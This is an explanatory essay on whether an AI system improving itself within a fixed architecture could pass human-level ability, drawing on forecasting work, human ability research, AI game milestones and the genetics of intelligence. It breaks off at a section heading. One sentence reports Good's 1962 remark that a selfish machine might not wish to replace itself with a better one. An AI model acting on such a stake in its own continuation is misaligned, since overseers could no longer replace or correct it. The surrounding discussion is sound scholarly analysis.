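# Can iterated self-improvement within a fixed architecture exceed human-level ability?

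## What the question asks

Iterated self-improvement within a fixed architecture means that an AI system repeatedly gets better by learning from its own work while its basic design stays the same. Forecasters disagree about how far this could go. Part of the case that it could go a long way is that people with very similar brains differ widely in ability. A pupil who never learns fractions and a classmate who goes on to prove theorems have brains with the same regions and kinds of cell, wired to the same general plan. If such small differences in the brain go with such large differences in ability, a machine that has just reached human level might have plenty of room to improve without anyone inventing a new kind of machine. That would help people waiting for a cure or a proof, but those counting on a visible breakthrough as a warning might not get one.

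Nobody can test this inference without first settling what "design", "improve" and "human level" mean.

### Networks, weights and search

The AI systems considered here are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a neural network as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes, inspired by the brain, and its weights as the numbers that represent how strongly one node connects to another. Each node multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output on.

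A small network might have three inputs, four nodes in a middle layer and one output. If every node feeds every node in the next layer, there are twelve connections into the middle layer and four out of it, each with its own weight. The architecture is the arrangement of nodes in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The values of the sixteen weights are not part of it. They start out random, and training changes them so that the outputs become better predictions, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes training more exactly. Someone supplies an architecture and a loss function, which scores how wrong the outputs are, and an optimiser then looks for weights that make the loss on the training data small.

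A large language model is the same sort of thing with billions of weights, trained mostly to predict some pieces of text from others. Most of the leading models of 2024 shared one architecture, the Transformer, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). A Transformer has the same design before and after months of training, but it is useful only afterwards, which is a fairly trivial version of the puzzle about brains.

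A trained network can answer immediately, or it can search first. Search here means using extra computation to examine alternatives before answering, without changing the network's weights. For example, a chess program can work through thousands of continuations before it moves, and a language model can write several attempts at a problem and compare them.

### Four kinds of change

A system that gets better has therefore changed in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them.

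1. More search with the same weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which the computation spent on training levels off at about the amount behind GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, while the computation spent on running the finished model grows a hundredfold.
2. New weights in the same network. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the method that many laboratories now use for mathematics and code. The model writes an answer that a program can check, and when the answer is right, further training makes that kind of text more likely. The network gains no nodes and no connections.
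3. A larger network of the same design. Give the toy network eight middle nodes in place of four and it has thirty-two weights, still in layers, each layer still feeding the next.
4. A new design. The Transformer was one when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. The interim report credits it with turning growing amounts of data and computation into better performance unusually efficiently.

In the strict sense of the question, the network's design and size both stay fixed, and a system may improve only through search and new weights. In the looser sense, only the design is fixed, and the network may also grow. Neither sense allows new designs. The two senses could easily have different answers. A network of sixteen weights can represent very little, however well anyone trains it, whereas a network that may grow has no such obvious ceiling, though it costs more as it grows.

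Some changes fit none of the four cleanly. If a developer connects a model to a calculator or a web browser, the system can do more even though the network hasn't changed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system, built-in tools included, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. This drawback is serious for the fixed-network question, because a gain from better tools can look just like a gain from better weights.

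### The self-improvement loop and Good's machine

Search and training can be combined in a self-improvement loop. The system spends extra computation on a problem to produce better answers than it normally would. A verifier, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, a test suite or another model, picks out the good ones. Training then adjusts the weights until the system gives answers of that quality without the extra computation, and the next round of search begins from there. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself.

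Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require a self-improvement process to run without people continually labelling or correcting its data, and each round to build on the results of earlier ones. A separate teacher model or verifier may take part, provided that the loop runs automatically once people have started it. Human level is a natural point of concern because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it is unclear what a model that learns from people's judgements of its work can go on learning from once it is as good as the judges.

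The self-improvement loop is often confused with the "intelligence explosion", an older and broader idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. Good's machine designs a successor that may share nothing with it except its purpose, while a system in a self-improvement loop produces only new weights for itself. AI that does AI research, now a realistic possibility, fits Good's idea when it produces new architectures.

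Three years before his famous 1965 paper, Good (1962) also considered the narrower possibility of growth within a fixed design. He remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger".

Later writers have tended not to distinguish the routes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what returns a mind would get from investing its thinking in "larger brains, faster brains, or better mind designs", and only the last of those needs a new architecture. His framing still applies to the loop. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if k is below one. Similarly, if each round of a self-improvement loop brings half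 the gain of the round before, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times the first gain, so it never exceeds twice the first gain however many rounds there are.

### Human level at what, and compared with whom

"Human level" means little unless we specify a task and a group of people to compare against. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that claims to have reached it depend on the benchmark and on which people took it. One of their examples is GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts in the relevant field average about 70% and the models cited in the paper scored 85–88%. Those models beat specialists at answering such questions, but the scores don't show whether they could run the specialists' laboratories.

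Researchers compare AI with very different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want to use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who take the same tests as the AI under the same conditions. They then work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it. They prefer this to asking whether the system beats the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty in an estimated maximum is hard to measure.

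*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares AI with working experts instead. Its human testers were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and the researchers timed each attempt. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, aims to compare AI with the best expert. At least two specialists attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. That baseline may be only the better of two attempts, and a third specialist might well have beaten it. Matching a whole team is a higher standard still. One of the milestones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer.

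A system could pass these marks years apart, or never reach some of them. Human parity therefore means parity with a specified group on specified tasks. It also depends on how much search the system may do, since the same weights might fall short of the experts when answering immediately but match them when given an hour.

Measuring ability above the human range, the span from weak to best human performance on a task, is harder still. Romero and colleagues propose a scale on which a question's difficulty depends on the proportion p of the world's population who could answer it. The level is −log p, with a base that they estimate separately for each ability. If the base is ten, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3, and a question that exactly one living person could answer is just below level 10. Nobody could answer a harder question, so the scale cannot be calibrated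 against people above the human range.

Forecasters get round this by extending the human range upwards. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) counts such gaps in doublings for a related milestone. If the best researcher at a company were worth four median ones, a lead of two doublings, then an AI with twice that lead over the best researcher would be four doublings ahead, or worth sixteen of the best. The definition is clear enough, but it assumes that the gap between people is a sensible unit for measuring ability above the human range.

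Competitive games offer something better. The Elo rating, which chess players use, depends only on results between opponents, so it has no top. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the handbook of the international chess federation, gives a formula for the expected score of a player who is D points ahead:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a rating lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The official table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) has the same figure. The stronger player should therefore score about three points in every four games, for example by winning three and losing one, or by winning two and drawing two.

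Each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds by the same factor. A program that gained 200 points in each of five rounds of self-improvement would finish 1,000 points up, and under the formula its expected score against the original version would be more than 99%. That would not show how it compares with people, because ratings are comparable only among players who have met, directly or through common opponents. A program that has played only its own earlier versions could be anywhere on the human scale.

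### The argument

The idea behind the question is simple enough that people tend to pick it up in passing, for instance from Yudkowsky's scale, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Grace (2015) sets it out in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* in order to dispute it. In her version, the slowest and the sharpest people have almost identical brains, so human-level ability must be a narrow band, and AI will cross it very quickly. A reader who replied to her concluded instead that intelligence far above the human level is physically possible, however long it takes to build. Another asked whether any one design might allow a wider range of ability than the range found among people.

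That last suggestion is the one at issue here. It concerns how far a design can go, and it leaves open how fast. It also leaves open which changes count as small ones, so that new weights, more search and a somewhat larger network could all qualify. Laid out in full, the argument has four steps, two premises and then two inferences:

1. Human brains are nearly alike in design.
2. Human abilities nevertheless differ widely.
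3. So small changes within one design can make a great difference to ability.
4. So an AI that reaches human parity can continue upward on the design it already has.

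## How wide the range of human ability is

The argument's seemingly obvious second premise, that human abilities differ widely, appears to conflict with the picture from which many people learn the argument. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws the scale of intelligence as a horizontal line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long stretch of line to their right. He puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic advantages, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks", but he thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two people apart.

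The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to a cultural gap. He had grown up on science fiction and expected to find a computer the size of Jupiter on the right. He concedes that this is generalising from fictional evidence. His better argument for room above Einstein is that evolution did not shape the brain for research. People have trillions of synapses but still need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how far Einstein is from the village idiot.

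Grace takes the other side. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, the research group she helped to found, argues that the range is wide. On most tasks, some people do hardly better than they would in a coma, and others perform at every level from there up to the world champion. The differences remain large among people who have trained in a field. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The best milers are about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although all runners' bodies have nearly the same design. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how common such differences are in mental work, or how much of them comes from general ability and how much from learning or character.

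To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. AI Impacts compares the human range with everything below it, not with how far ability could extend above it. Most of Yudkowsky's line lies above the human range. That range could easily be large compared with what is below it and tiny compared with what is above. The two sides do disagree about whether Einstein is further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from a chimpanzee, and the answer depends on what the line measures.

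If the scale measures distance between brain designs, Yudkowsky is surely right, but people with similar designs can still differ greatly in ability. AI Impacts gives the example of brain-dead patients, whose brains often have much the same architecture as healthy ones. If the scale measures rank, Einstein belongs at the far right of humanity, but rank doesn't show how far ahead he is. If it measures output, Hofstadter has a good case. Forecasters most want to know how much effort it takes to build a machine at each level of ability, and for that we have to look at how long machines took to reach each one.

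### Why IQ cannot give multiples

An IQ score is a rank, not an amount of intelligence, though it began as a ratio. According to *Developmental and Cognitive Characteristics of "High-Level Potentialities" (Highly Gifted) Children*, the German psychologist Stern introduced it in 1911 as a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, times 100. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. David Wechsler, an American psychologist, later replaced this with statistical standardisation. Test designers now set the average at 100 and choose how widely scores spread. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* gives the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, as 15 on Wechsler's tests and 16 on the Stanford-Binet test. About 68% of people therefore score between 85 and 115 on a Wechsler test. Someone two standard deviations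 above average scores 130 on a Wechsler test and 132 on the Stanford-Binet, with no difference in ability.

Ratios between scores on such a scale don't measure how many times more able one person is than another, because they depend on the average and standard deviation the designers chose. An IQ of 130 is 1.86 times an IQ of 70. If the designers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 700 and 300, a ratio of 2.33. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

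### Ratios between the best and the worst

Wechsler himself went looking for real ratios. For a book of 1935 he collected some ninety sets of measurements, covering from about 200 people to nearly 100,000, and in each he divided the figure for the 999th person in every thousand by the figure for the 2nd. William Stephenson's 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the results. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight and 2.50 for speed at sorting cards. It reached 3.81 on a hard learning test. The ratios tended to rise with the complexity of the ability, but few went much above three, and Wechsler concluded that people differ less than we suppose. (His list also has a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, which means little for the reason just given.)

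Stephenson liked the book but thought the small ratios depended on the choice of units. His counterexample came from University College London, where about 400 applicants a year took an intelligence test. The 2nd and 999th in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought a test with more questions would widen the gap, and that a mixed enough group of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds.

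Judging by arithmetic alone, I think he was right about mental tests. The ratio is close to one when a test is easy enough for nearly everyone to get full marks, and there is no finite ratio when it is so hard that the weakest people score zero.

The same difficulty undermines a popular argument for a wide range. The argument is that an ordinary person could contribute nothing to inventing general relativity or solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each, so on such tasks they are level with a chimpanzee and far below Einstein. This is circular, because we chose those tasks for being at the limit of what the best people can do. If the range of human ability were a hundredth as wide, there would still be problems that only the best people could solve, and people would still cite them. It is fairer to take a whole field,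 such as research on algorithms, and ask how much people of different ability add to it. Most people may well add almost nothing, but the choice of task wouldn't have guaranteed that result.

### Output

Studies of output come closest to this fairer test. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley counted the publications and patents of scientists in several research laboratories. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* reports that he found a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Most researchers produced little and a few produced an enormous amount. AI Impacts, citing Shockley's paper, reports that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous.

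*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), the largest modern study, supports this. It examined 198 samples totaling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. It excluded supervisors' ratings because employers often push those into a bell curve. Most of the people were researchers, whom the study scored by the number of papers each had published in the top five journals of a field over nine and a half years. A power law, which allows for far more extreme performers, fitted these counts better than a bell curve in all 54 fields.

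The bell curve was rather easy to beat. Everyone in the sample of researchers had at least one such paper, so the counts cluster near the minimum, and a symmetrical curve was unlikely to fit them. Beating a bell curve also doesn't establish a power law. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that a log-normal distribution usually seems to fit better and that many papers fail to separate the two properly. Either way, output is clearly unequal. In Poland, the most productive tenth of scientists write as much as half of all publications, according to *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024). They are probably not just writing weak papers. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) finds that the most prolific tenth typically place two to three times as large a share of their work in leading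 journals as other scientists do, though the gap was smaller in chemical engineering in the mid-1990s, at 25% against 17%.

Large differences in output don't require large differences in ability. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper means clearing eight hurdles in a row, among them thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, and persisting after criticism. If a researcher's chance of clearing each hurdle is pᵢ, the rate of publication is proportional to the product

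p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at every hurdle then produces 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much as the average researcher. Such people are rare. If the eight abilities were independent, only one person in 256 would be even slightly above the median in all of them. Wechsler had separately come to believe that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, and that this produces the vast difference in what they achieve. Wechsler's twofold ratios and Shockley's tenfold ones can therefore both be right.

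Some of the inequality may have nothing to do with ability. Early success brings money, students and attention, which make later success easier. This process, called cumulative advantage, can turn equal talents into very unequal careers. Joo and co-authors found in 229 datasets that power laws were more likely in complex jobs and in jobs with more autonomy, which they interpret as conditions that help advantages build up. Luck can also produce inequality. 80,000 Hours points out that a lottery has extremely unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance. It still judges that part of the inequality in science is predictable, since school students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications.

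Most work is much less unequal than this. 80,000 Hours estimates that in many ordinary jobs, the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the output and the top 1% produce 3–4%. The premise that people differ widely is therefore much better supported for research, which forecasters care about most, than for routine work.

### How long AI took to cross the range

If a machine that matches the best humans takes only a little more effort to build than one that matches the weakest, AI should cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts checked this prediction against history in 2020.

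| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years between | Human standard at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Highest rating any person has held |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | World's top-ranked player |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | World champion |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | A strong professional |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | The better of two practised annotators |

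The chess figures are the most detailed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from when a program had an Elo rating of about 800, typical of a beginner, though that date comes from a chart without clear sources. The period ends when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen later set. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. Ending the period with that match would still give 40 years.

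The human range is therefore about 2,080 Elo points. By the formula in the previous section, a beginner could expect to score roughly one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen at his peak. The best program of July 2020 was rated 3558, some 680 points above Carlsen's record, so its lead over the best human was only about a third of the human range. This comparison is rough because programs and people are rated on different lists.

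Go programs also took a long time to reach top human level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates this to the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. A newer version later beat that AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games. The result in draughts was less decisive. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Thirteen years later researchers worked out how to play perfectly from the opening position, so there turned out to be little room to improve on the best human.

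The StarCraft figure stops short of the best human players, because *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the count when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional five games to nil. Even this win is open to dispute, because many observers complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa thinks the complaint is mostly correct (*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019). The following summer, AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That rank is among the best 135 or so, but below the very best.

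Only ImageNet, a test of identifying what is in a photograph, fits the prediction of a quick crossing of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that image classifiers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. But the human figures are weak. The untrained group was five people, the researchers and some friends, with a median accuracy of 81%. The trained standard was one annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody does this competitively, so we don't know how good a very talented person could become.

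The contrast may arise because human beginners at chess start very near the bottom of the scale of ability. The first complete chess program seems to have played at about their level. People have no particular evolved aptitude for chess, whereas everyone who can see has a brain well suited to recognising objects and a lifetime of practice at it. If this explanation is right, the width of the human range varies a great deal from task to task, and Yudkowsky's line would look different for each one.

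A more basic weakness of all these crossing times is that they measure the progress of whole fields, with better hardware, more effort and new designs all contributing. Chess programs of 2006 ran on vastly faster computers than those of 1957, and many more people had worked on them. Designs changed too. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which the Go programs of the 1980s did not, and on ImageNet the winning network of 2012 had a different architecture from the 152-layer network of 2015. The crossing times therefore don't show how long any single design would have needed, or whether it would have crossed the human range at all. AlphaGo Zero, which went from random play to beyond the best humans in days, is much more relevant to that question. AI Impacts itself says that past crossing times would be less informative if future progress came mainly from self-improvement.

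### Human groups on a capabilities index

More recent work compares models with people on many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, condenses each model's benchmark scores into one number. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the same data, treating each group as another model.

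The average person scored 0.55. Skilled generalists, typically people with advanced education answering questions outside their own subject, scored 1.54. Domain experts scored 2.54, committees of them 2.97 and top performers 4.53. The leading models passed the average person in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. If the trend continues, they will reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

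That would be about five years from average to best, much faster than in chess, although AI developers have had far more money and computing power in those years than chess programmers ever had. The range is still not negligible. The domain expert is exactly halfway between the average person and the top performer, 1.99 from each, so a model that has just matched the experts still has half the range to cover.

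These figures apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks. The lab removed eight of its 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the domain expert, mostly because of missing data. Researchers tend to give ordinary people common-sense tests and experts hard science tests, so the two groups have few tests in common. Most groups had only two to four scores. On one mathematics benchmark, a single doctoral student in computer science represents the skilled generalists, and a single Olympiad gold medallist represents the top performers.

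Later in 2026 the lab replaced the single line with four, so that each test-taker has four abilities and each benchmark weights them differently. A test-taker's expected score depends on how the weighted sum of the abilities compares with the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab then named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively.

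On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had already passed every human group. The best model score on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test, was 94.6%, against 81.2% for experts. On a test of hazardous chemistry it was 80.9%, against 43.3% for experts. The lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science, which seems right, since experts trained in one part of chemistry are at a disadvantage on a test that covers all of it. On abstract puzzles, the leading models at the end of August 2026 were probably above the average person and close to the skilled generalist, but still behind domain experts. If the trend continues, they should match domain experts in spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. On long practical tasks, they were just reaching the level of the skilled generalist and were on course to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. The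 fourth ability covers older question-answering tests, where the human lead means little because nobody has run these tests on the newest models.

The four-ability version is more believable than a single line, but the data barely determine it, because only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with those assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the leading models were below the average person on abstract puzzles but close to passing every human group on practical tasks.

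### Whether ability lies on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale of intelligence, human or artificial, can be more than an arbitrary composite. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Reducing that to one number requires dividing the possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. A system might score 3.56 under one scheme and very differently under another that is about equally plausible. IQ tests have the same problem. Language models can now score above the human average on them, but even if IQ puzzles correlate with wider abilities in people, we have no reason to assume that they do in machines.

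If this is right, averaging could partly explain why AI has stayed within the human range for so long. A system that is far better than anyone at recalling facts but worse than a child at some simple puzzle may have a middling overall score. That score may stay middling for years while individual abilities move from far below the human range to far above it. The overall score would then look like a slow climb past one person after another, even though no individual ability improved that way.

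The objection weakens Yudkowsky's diagram, and Hofstadter's correction of it, more than it weakens the premise that people differ widely in ability. That premise doesn't depend on ranking people along a single line, because it is enough that some people are far better than others at chess or at proving theorems.

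## What makes similar brains differ in ability

One person may be far better than another at proving theorems because they have a slightly larger brain, fewer faults in it, or just more years spent on mathematics. The cause matters when reasoning from people to machines. A larger brain is like a larger network of the same design, and more learning is like new weights in the same network. It is harder to draw conclusions from a difference in faults, because repairing a damaged machine doesn't show that anyone could improve an undamaged one.

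### Brain volume

People with larger brains tend to score higher on IQ tests, but the link is weak. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ (the square of the correlation). People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average should score about 3.6 points above average. Among people with the same brain volume, the standard deviation of IQ would still be about 14.6 points, compared with 15 for everyone.

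Earlier estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence were higher. The first study to use brain scans on healthy men found a correlation of 0.51, and the first pooled analysis, in 2005, found 0.33. Pietschnig and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a general tendency for early studies to exaggerate. Estimates also depend on method, partly because some analysts adjust a study's result upwards if its participants were unusually alike. When the team tried the reasonable combinations of methods and studies, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26. Studies with better intelligence tests tend to find stronger correlations, up to 0.39 according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. Even a correlation of 0.39 would leave about 85% of the variance in intelligence unexplained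 by brain size.

### Twins and DNA

Genetic differences account for much more of the variance than brain volume does, though estimates of how much depend heavily on the method. Heritability is the share of the variance in a population that goes with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The simplest formula doubles the difference between the two correlations. If IQ scores correlate at 0.85 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins, the estimate is 0.70. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that twin and sibling studies put the heritability of general intelligence at about 0.6 to 0.8.

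Researchers can also study DNA directly. Van den Berg and colleagues combined data on 490,700 people, the largest such study of intelligence so far, and found 620 common genetic variants associated with test scores. A typical common variant shifts a person's score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale. All the common variants together, including those too weak to identify individually, accounted for 16% of the variance in scores, and for 23% among people who took the test at their first visit.

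That is far below 60–80%, partly because methods based on common variants mostly miss rare ones. Height has a similar gap. Common variants account for about 40% of its variance, while its total heritability is about 80%. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* suggests that rare variants outside the protein-coding genes may account for much of the rest.

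The intelligence test was also crude. It had only 13 or 14 questions, and the scores of people who took it twice correlated at about 0.6. Random error adds variance that genes can't explain. If we treat 0.6 as the test's reliability, a heritability of 0.22 for the measured score becomes 0.22/0.6, or about 0.37, for the underlying ability. The largest analysis was even noisier, because the researchers estimated scores for the 38% of participants who had never taken the test.

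The twin figures may also be too high. *A modeling of complex trait phenotypic variance determinants* points out that twin studies usually ignore any correlation between genes and environments. Twin studies also count the effects of particular combinations of genetic variants, which are left out by methods that add up each variant's separate effect.

Better tests close some of the gap. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) used a different statistical method and full IQ tests on 6,495 British children. Its DNA-based estimates were 0.46 at age four and 0.56 at age sixteen, close to the twin range. These figures are less secure than those from the larger study because the sample is fairly small for this kind of work and the researchers filled in some missing scores.

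We could know a trait's heritability exactly and still not know how the genes make a difference. Suppose a variant makes children slightly fonder of reading. They read more, their parents buy them more books, and by sixteen they have larger vocabularies. A twin study would count the difference in vocabulary as genetic, although most of the mechanism is practice. Conversely, genes build our fingers, but the number of fingers has low heritability because most people who are missing one lost it in an accident.

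Some evidence supports such indirect routes. Malawsky and colleagues found that genetic variants that parents carried but did not pass on still helped predict their child's IQ. Those variants cannot have acted inside the child, but they may have affected how the parents behaved. The result could also come from people choosing partners like themselves or from differences in ancestry.

In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, Lin and Plomin (2025) followed 10,000 children and gave each a score that adds up the effects of many common genetic variants. The score predicted almost none of the variance in their abilities in infancy but 12% by early adulthood, and children with higher scores improved faster. Their brains may have learned more from each lesson, or they may have sought out more lessons. An AI developer who wanted to copy their advantage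 would need to know which, but the heritability estimate would be the same in either case.

### Broken parts

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), Matthew Barnett suggests that faults in otherwise similar brains can cause large differences in ability. If one randomly chosen part broke in each of 100 identical widget-making machines, some would stop, others would slow down or fail occasionally, and a few would carry on as before because the broken part didn't matter. The machines would then differ enormously in output, although their designs would still be almost the same. Barnett thinks something similar explains why some people can't learn calculus however hard they try. He expects that people with no faults would learn at very similar speeds, but there are no such people, so even the ablest differ somewhat.

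Harmful mutations are the genetic equivalent of broken parts. Copying DNA introduces some in every generation, and natural selection slowly removes them because carriers leave fewer surviving children. A person's mutation load is the set of slightly harmful variants they carry.

A simple equation shows why selection never finishes the job. Let u be the chance that a given gene picks up a harmful mutation in one generation, and let s be the proportion by which carrying a copy reduces the number of surviving children. If a share q of all copies of the gene are harmful, selection removes about s × q of them in each generation. The share stops changing when arrivals equal removals, which happens when

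q = u / s

If u is one in 100,000 and s is 1%, q settles at one copy in 1,000. If s is 10%, q is one in 10,000. Very harmful variants are therefore rare, while mildly harmful ones last long enough to build up across thousands of genes. (The equation assumes that a single copy is enough to do harm.)

AI Impacts uses this balance to argue that differences in human ability are weak evidence of how hard it would be to improve a human-level mind. If new mutations often damage thinking, people will differ in ability whether or not the undamaged brain is close to the best possible. Similarly, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, even though adding a random piece doesn't improve it.

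The evidence suggests that mutation load lowers ability. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants were clearly associated with test scores, and in all 26 the variants were associated with lower scores. The estimated losses ranged from about a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one, or roughly 4 to 15 points on an IQ scale. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction of effect in 76,783 people without schizophrenia. Malawsky and colleagues also report a strong relationship between how hard selection has acted against losing a gene and how much its loss lowers test scores.

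We would expect that relationship from a balance between mutation and selection, but it doesn't prove that selection was favouring intelligence. Variants that harm the brain often harm other organs, and people with a heart defect may have fewer children for reasons unrelated to their test scores.

Rare variants that break genes are plentiful, but together they explain little of the variation in ability. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* analysed 649,321 different rare variants that cut a protein short, in 454,787 people. Yet rare variants in protein-coding genes account for only about 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. Malawsky and colleagues put the figure at 1.4% for children aged four. At that age, variants that disable a gene had an effect 3.9 times as large near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top, but this difference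 had disappeared by sixteen. Rare broken genes therefore help to explain why some young children struggle, but explain very little about why one adult is much better at mathematics than another.

The rest of the load may be in places these studies didn't look, such as rare variants outside the genes, or in common variants that do slight harm. But a common variant comes in two versions, and it's often unclear why the one associated with slightly lower scores should count as broken. Barnett broadens the idea further by including procrastination and a wandering mind in lectures. Almost any weakness would count as a broken part on that definition, which makes the broken-parts explanation very hard to test.

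### Learning and competence

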